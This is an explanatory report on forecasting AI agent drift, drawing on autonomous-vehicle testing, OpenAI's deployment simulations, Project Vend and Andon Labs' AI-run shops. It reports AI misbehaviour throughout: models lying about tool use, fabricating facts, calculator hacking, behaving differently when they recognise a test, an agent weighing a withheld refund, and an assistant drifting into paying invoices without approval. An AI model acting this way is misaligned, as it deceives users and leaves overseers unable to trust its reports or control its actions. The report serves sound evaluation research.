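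The network learns by trial and error which moves make the test most informative. This is difficult because nearly all driving is uneventful, so few moments are useful for training. The researchers therefore estimate the risk of a crash within a short period, such as the next second. They delete the moments without such a risk from the training data and join up the rest. In one experiment, this removed 80.5 percent of drives entirely and 99.3 percent of all time steps. The tested car still drives the whole route, because the deletion affects only the network's training.

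Each crash in the test then gets an importance weight, as with the oversampled triggers, so it counts for less if it follows a move that is rarer in real traffic than in the test. The office assistant's weights became extremely uneven because every session changed them. Feng and colleagues largely avoid this by leaving most moves at their natural probabilities, so those moves don't affect the weight.

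Estimating the crash rate on a simulated two-lane highway to within 30 percent took about 190 million drives of 400 metres each, or 47 million miles, with ordinary traffic. With the trained network, it took 91,000 drives, or about 23,000 miles, which is 2,100 times fewer. The improvement was similar at a busy simulated roundabout and somewhat smaller for 25-kilometre trips.

To check the method, they simulated about 234 million drives in ordinary traffic and 3.15 million with the network. The tested car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the second group. After weighting, the crash rates agreed within the precision of the test, as did the types of crash and the speeds at impact.

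They also put a real car on two test tracks and fed simulated traffic into its driving software. The estimates reached the target precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other. The paper reports a speed-up of around 100,000 times, but this is relative to 21 to 25 million ordinary drives, which would have been impractical to make on a track.

The large check compares one simulation with another, so it supports the weighting but doesn't show that the simulated traffic matches real roads. The simulator covers only other vehicles and the road layout, so it couldn't find a fault that appears only in rain. A test can also produce more crashes and still be inaccurate. When the network learned from drives it had controlled itself, crashes became more frequent, but the test underestimated the true crash rate.

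### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers, published in September 2026, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through the end of June. Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, which implies about 3 such crashes instead of 58. They had 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

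Waymo tries to make the comparison fair by giving more weight to human crash rates in the areas where its cars drive most. It also corrects the human figures for injury crashes not reported to the police. It can't adjust for the time of day, and the figures exclude freeways.

Waymo's total is very close to the 275 million miles from the RAND calculation, but it doesn't meet that test, which requires a single unchanging system and no deaths. Its miles come from many software and hardware releases, and Waymo doesn't report deaths separately. Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human driving would cause only about three deaths over that distance.

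Combining data from different releases can also hide a recent problem. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes over its first 5 million miles, it would add only three or four crashes to a total of about 180.

According to Waymo, its peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles found a 92 percent reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, reached a similar general conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

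Companies reveal less about how realistic their simulators are. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waabi, another developer, gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7 percent, using its own method to compare how its software drives in simulation and in reality. Other companies don't share similar measurements, though Waymo says its internal tests show the highest realism so far.

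### When regulators accept simulation

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as UN Regulation 185. The regulation requires manufacturers to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

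Simulation can be part of that evidence, but the manufacturer has to show that the simulator is credible. A global technical regulation developed alongside Regulation 185 also requires testing on tracks and real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers must also monitor their cars after release and report what happens.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft technical regulation does not rely on explicit performance metrics. A large total of simulated miles would therefore not be enough for approval. The FIA, the international motoring federation, describes the new rules as a beginning, not final proof that the technology works.

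### Where the analogy fails

The crash-rate formula works only if each chance c stays the same. In that case, 100 cars driving a million miles each provide as much evidence as one car driving 100 million miles. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, calls this "invariance of everything". It is the best case because all past evidence is then certainly relevant.

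Real fleets don't quite meet this condition, since their software changes. But Waymo evaluates each new configuration before using it on the road, so it knows when the changes happen. An assistant with memory can change after any session, and usually nobody tests it before the next.

The order of events therefore matters. Suppose the office assistant handles ten urgent invoices a week for 26 weeks. Praise for a quick payment makes it stop asking for approval, and a costly fraud makes it start again. If the praise comes at the start of week 1 and the fraud at the start of week 26, the assistant pays 250 invoices without asking but ends up cautious. If we swap the two events, it pays only 10 without asking but ends up careless. By contrast, a car with fixed software would have the same expected number of crashes whichever of two separate dangers it met first.

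The order of events does matter in driving over a few seconds. In one simulated crash from Feng and colleagues, a driver cut in and forced the tested car to brake. About 2.8 seconds later, another driver changed lanes and caused the crash. The researchers could remove the 28 uneventful time steps in between and still train the network on how the two moves combined.

The office assistant's uneventful sessions are harder to remove because they may be what changes its behaviour. For example, it may change after the user approves hundreds of small invoices without comment. Researchers would have to know how each session affects behaviour months later before they could decide which ones to drop, and that is what the experiment is supposed to find out. Applying the highway test's 2,100-fold speed-up would also reduce 3,600 sessions to fewer than two, which is too few for the assistant to develop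 a habit that forms over six months.

Driving simulation also offers little precedent for simulating long periods. Waymo says quality becomes harder to maintain as a simulation gets longer, and its example of a long scene is negotiating passage in a narrow lane.

### What still transfers

The arithmetic of crash rates does apply to frozen copies of the assistant. A laboratory would still have to get the assistant to session 3,000, but it could then save it and give thousands of copies one test invoice each, including many from unusual situations. Weighting the results by how often each situation occurs in real offices would give a precise estimate of how the assistant behaves at that point.

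Drift researchers could also define their operating conditions as carefully as car developers do. Waymo's comparison applies to surface streets in five metropolitan areas, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Researchers should state the memory system, tools, kinds of user, number of sessions and update schedule that a drift result covers. A result for an assistant that serves one bookkeeper may not hold for one that a whole department shares.

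The UN rules require separate proof that the simulator is credible, and the same requirement should apply to simulated users and offices. A high average score may not be enough, because ordinary situations can dominate the average while the simulation matches reality poorly in the rare situations that matter most.

Waymo lets anyone download its crash records and mileage, so outside researchers can repeat its calculations. Agent developers could publish incidents together with the number of sessions, since incidents alone don't give a rate. They would also need to report how many sessions each agent had already completed. Suppose assistants pay 1 percent of invoices without asking before session 3,000 and 10 percent afterwards, but only 2 percent of the invoices in the data come from the later period. The combined rate would be 1.18 percent, which would nearly hide the tenfold increase.

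## Comparing laboratory runs with real deployments

To check a simulated deployment against a real one, researchers have to write down how they expect the model to behave and then measure that behaviour in the real deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check at OpenAI for new versions of the model behind ChatGPT.

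### Replaying real conversations

Researchers took a random sample of messages that users had sent to the current model. They cut each conversation off after the sampled message and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model then checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies showing each kind was the forecast rate of that misbehaviour for the new model. After the release, the same grader checked a sample of the new model's real replies.

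The study uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They come from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample leaves out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so it contains little that resembles the office assistant's work. Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

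The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They replaced them on April 20, after making the simulation more realistic. By then people had been using GPT-5.4 for weeks, but nobody on the team looked at the real results until April 21, so the team made the final forecasts without knowing the outcome. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

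### Good on large changes, poor on small ones

The table shows five of the 20 categories, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

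The simulation predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly. But for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something, the real rate was 21 times the forecast, and the forecast also got the direction of change wrong.

For disallowed content, the researchers compared the method with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Across three releases, 13 rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92 percent), and the difficult prompts predicted 7 (54 percent). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism, where they drew no unsafe replies from any model and so predicted no change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 changes and the difficult prompts on 7.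 On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, but some of these behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, so anyone who knew which behaviours were common and which were rare would get a high correlation.

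The researchers' main test was whether the simulation could beat a much simpler forecast, that every rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the real counts. If a behaviour occurs K times in N replies and the forecast rate is p, then

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

and a lower loss is better. The simulation had a lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so it failed the test. Its forecast for fabricated facts cost it the most, and without that category its average loss would have been lower than that of the old rates. Calculator hacking cost it the second most, but leaving out only that category would still have given the old rates a narrow win. The simulation did better on the rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, where its forecast was closer in 8 of 11 categories. It was closer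 in only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

A drift forecast should be tested against the same baseline, a guess of no change. If the office assistant's behaviour barely changes in six months, that guess will be hard to beat, and an elaborate simulation could easily do worse.

### Two sources of error

Williams and colleagues also worked out where the errors came from. They ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation a second time, using conversations from its own deployment instead of GPT-5.2's. This gives three rates for each behaviour:

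- A, the forecast, from GPT-5.2's conversations
- B, the simulated rate from GPT-5.4's own conversations
- C, the real rate

The total error is then a product of two parts:

A / C = (A / B) × (B / C)

A/B shows the effect of a different mix of conversations, and B/C shows the effect of differences between the simulation and the real product. With a perfect simulation of the product, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The simulated environment must therefore account for at least a factor of eight in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the real product's. They have since corrected this.

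The real rates also changed from week to week while the same model was in use. For a typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions during these periods, so we can't tell how much of the variation came from users. Either way, a rising rate in the logs is poor evidence of drift. An office assistant might pay more invoices without asking in December because users send more urgent requests before the holidays. Giving copies of the assistant the same test invoices every week avoids this problem.

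OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If 1,000 customers each ran 20 sessions a day, a failure in one of every 200,000 sessions would still happen about every ten days.

### Simulated tools and public conversations

An agent's next reply may involve hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model make them on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with a coding agent. The simulator had the original tool results, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services.

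GPT-5.4 then compared real and simulated continuations of the same work and tried to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. With all of the information, it did so 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. However, the simulator was also GPT-5.4, and a different judge might notice things that this one missed. The test also covers only one continuation at a time, so small errors that go unnoticed in a single session could still build up in a memory store over 3,600 sessions.

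Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. In 63.9 percent of comparisons, the team could correctly tell from the public conversations which of two models would behave better.

Predictions from public chat data are much less accurate for agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories closest to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, so the two figures probably use different kinds of average. The lower accuracy for agents is not surprising,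 because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways with GPT-5.2. They showed transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. They also looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how the oversight process works.

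| Measure | Real use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The copy classified 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, nearly the same share as for real ones. On all three measures, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. Obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, made the traditional tests recognizable.

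Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers edited models' reasoning. Removing thoughts about being in a test made covert behaviour more common, and inserting them made it less common. But awareness doesn't always improve behaviour. Andon Labs has reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable, while running a simulated business, considered withholding a refund because the customer was simulated and couldn't be harmed.

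If awareness stayed constant, it would make a drift test less sensitive. If it changes during the run, it can hide drift or look like drift. Suppose the office assistant always asks for approval when it suspects a test. If it suspects a share s of the test invoices, and would pay a share x without asking in real use, the laboratory measures

(1 − s) × x

If x doubles from 10 to 20 percent over the run while s rises from zero to one half, because the assistant has noticed that its user is active at all hours, the measured figure is 10 percent at both ends and the laboratory reports no drift. An assistant with a memory could also record its suspicion, so one careless detail in session 200 might affect the remaining 3,400 sessions.

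### One reply from a fixed model

The OpenAI study is good evidence that replayed conversations can forecast how often a new model misbehaves, but it doesn't test whether they can forecast drift. Each simulation ends after one reply, so the model never has to respond to the consequences of what it wrote, and nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. The researchers saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in early experiments, but that finding concerned how accurately they could estimate misbehavior rates within a conversation. For GPT-5.4, the real deployment results also covered only two weeks, from day 7 to day 21 after release.

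The method could still be used in a drift test. A laboratory could take 1,000 real requests and have the office assistant answer each one twice, once with its memory store from day 1 and once with its store from day 180. The requests and the model are the same, so any difference between the answers comes from the memories or from chance. Repeating the test with a store from a shortened run would show whether that store affects behaviour in the same way as the day-180 store.

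### A simulated shop and a real one

Vending-Bench and Project Vend offer a comparison over a longer period. Backlund and Petersson's Vending-Bench simulates a vending-machine business. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview with Backlund and Petersson, the first version of the shop used almost exactly the same code as the benchmark. They replaced the simulated parts with real sales and had it working in about three days.

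| | Vending-Bench 2 | Project Vend |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One simulated year | Real time, since 2025 |
| Customers | Simulated | Anthropic's staff |
| Model | The same throughout a run | Sonnet 3.7, then 4.0, then 4.5 |
| Repeats | Five runs per model | One continuing business |
| Human help | None | Stocking shelves and undoing bad decisions |

In the real deployment, staff used the company's chat system to order odd items, such as tungsten cubes, and talked the agent into selling them at a loss. Backlund and Petersson had imagined an agent that studied sales data and chose snacks. A simulator built around snack sales would have missed most of the experiences in the agent's records.

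The shop improved in its second phase, and Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. It's impossible to tell why, because Anthropic and Andon Labs kept making changes throughout and didn't run an unchanged copy of the shop for comparison. They changed the model, rewrote the instructions and added tools, including one that showed what each item had cost. They also opened shops in New York and London and gave the agent, Claudius, an AI manager called Seymour Cash.

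Even the effect of the manager is unclear. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The staff who used the shop had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. The fall in discounts could therefore reflect a firmer agent, the new manager or less interested customers. Anthropic later handed the shop to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who were still keen to trick the agent.

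People also interrupted events that might otherwise have changed the agent. They stopped an illegal contract to buy onions at a fixed price, and took back control after Claudius announced that an employee had been elected chief executive. In the Journal's trial, a reporter also had to receive the goods, stock the machine and log its contents, according to the newspaper To Vima.

The simulation has since incorporated lessons from real businesses. Epoch AI notes that Vending-Bench 2 added adversarial suppliers and delays. This probably makes the benchmark more realistic, but the deployments that supplied those lessons can't also serve as an independent test of it.

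### Stores, a café and a village

The project soon expanded beyond the office. By August 2025, it involved seven vending machines, six models and more than 500 human users (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). Within a year of the first machine, Andon Labs had AI-run stores and cafés (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026).

Two of these businesses show how memory can fail in long use. In Stockholm, a café agent running on Google's Gemini bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that an Andon Labs employee blamed the model's limited input, because the agent forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted. In San Francisco, a Claude-based manager called Luna dismissed a shop worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026),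 in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written. Both are reliability failures like those that AgingBench measures.

In both businesses, drift is hard to separate from other influences. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that humans reviewed and carried out Luna's decision. At the café, Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, which seemed to do better. But Gemini had run the café when newspaper stories about its opening brought unusual customers, so the two models faced different conditions. The San Francisco store also attracts attention because an AI runs it, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the store beyond marketing.

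The AI Village is a longer public record of agents at work. Since April 2025, AI Digest has given several models their own computers and had them pursue shared goals while the public watches. It changes the goals regularly and adds new models as developers release them. A change in the agents' behaviour over a year could therefore come from a new task or a new model as easily as from accumulated memories. The record is more useful for finding incidents to test under controlled conditions in a laboratory than for explaining such changes.

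### Copying a business partway through

Andon Labs, Backlund and Petersson's company, has begun to do this with its own businesses. In a 2026 talk, Petersson described copying a real business at a chosen moment, including everything the agent had accumulated, and continuing the copy in simulation. The company did this because a real incident happens only once, so nobody can tell how likely it was, and because agents in fully simulated businesses tend to notice that they are in a simulation. Petersson reports that agents in the copies seem much less aware of this, especially during the first few turns.

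In one incident at an AI-run radio station, Gemini agreed to play a song strongly associated with Nazi marches. The team copied the station and repeated the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90 percent of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it, though 25 trials without a failure only rule out rates above about 11 percent.

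This is close to a same-agent comparison, because the copy starts from the real agent's history. But the team measured the response to one request and did not follow the copies for months. To test a forecast of drift, the team would have to copy a store on day 42, run the copy to a simulated day 180, and compare it with the real store on day 180. Neither Andon Labs' projects nor OpenAI's study includes this test.

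### A protocol for the office assistant

A developer could do it with the office assistant by following 20 offices for 180 days.

1. **Record the deployment.** The developer logs every session, update, tool change and human correction, and saves each assistant's memory store weekly. Each week, it gives a frozen copy of every assistant the same 1,000 test invoices and records the percentage paid without asking. It also tests a copy with an empty memory. If the empty copy changes too, the cause is the model, its instructions or its tools, and not its memories.
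2. **Compress the first six weeks.** The laboratory reruns the first 840 sessions with simulated users and adjusts the simulation until it reproduces what happened. A match at this stage proves little, because the researchers already know the answer. They should also check whether a model can tell the simulated sessions from the real ones.
3. **Freeze the forecast.** On day 42, the laboratory copies all 20 assistants and runs the copies to a simulated day 180. At five minutes a session, the remaining 2,760 sessions take 230 hours, so the forecast is ready before day 55. The researchers publish it with a margin of error and agree not to look at later results until the deployment ends.
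4. **Compare size, direction and timing.** They score the forecast against the real results and against simple guesses.
5. **Restore the missing causes.** If the forecast is wrong, they add back what the simulation left out, one cause at a time.

In an invented example of the fourth step, the real assistants at the start paid 2 percent of test invoices without asking, and on day 42 they paid 6 percent without asking. The two simple guesses are that the figure stays at 6 percent or that it keeps rising at the same rate.

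| Day | Shortened run | No change | Straight line | Real deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 16% | 6% | 10.6% | 8% |
| 120 | 21% | 6% | 13.4% | 10% |
| 180 | 25% | 6% | 19.1% | 24% |
| Average error (points) | 6.7 | 8.0 | 3.6 | |

The shortened run correctly predicted the direction of the change by day 180 and almost its exact size. But it put most of the drift before day 90, when in reality most came after day 120, and on average the straight line was more accurate. A developer who relied on the shortened run would have looked for the problem months too early, and might have stopped looking by the time it appeared. The timing error is also a clue to its cause. For example, simulated users who object too rarely could strengthen the habit too soon.

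Twenty offices are enough for a rough comparison. If the result varies between offices with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 95 percent margin of error on the average is about 4.7 points, which is too wide to distinguish 24 percent from 20 percent.

### Finding out what was missing

For the fifth step, suppose the simulation left out four things: timers that follow the calendar, users who check less over time, changes in the office's tools and prices, and the rare incidents recorded in the logs. The researchers could run the basic version, then versions that each add one of the four, and then a version with all four. Williams and colleagues similarly separated the simulated environment from the mix of conversations.

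Restoring causes one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppose the basic version ends at 10 percent, restoring the timers raises it to 12, and restoring the changing users instead raises it to 13. If the effects added up, restoring both would give 15 percent. But an assistant that forgets its approval rule after 30 days may do much more harm once its user has stopped checking, so the real figure could be 24 percent. The researchers should therefore also start from the full version and remove each cause in turn. That makes ten versions, or 50 runs with five repeats of each. The laboratory can do all 50 runs at the same time, so they would take 12.5 days, the length of one complete run.

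A forecast made on day 42 can't account for a manager telling one assistant on day 70 to stop making payments without approval. The researchers could state in advance that the forecast assumes no such corrections, and report the affected offices separately. Dropping those offices would make the assistant look more stable than it was, because managers are most likely to step in where drift is worst. To explain the results afterwards, the researchers can give the simulated assistant the same correction on the same date.

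If the researchers repair the simulation after seeing the real results, a better match shows only that their explanation fits those 20 offices. With enough adjustments, they could probably make several wrong explanations fit. They then have to test the repaired simulation by forecasting results for a new group of offices, preferably in a later period, since offices in the same six months share the same news and software updates.
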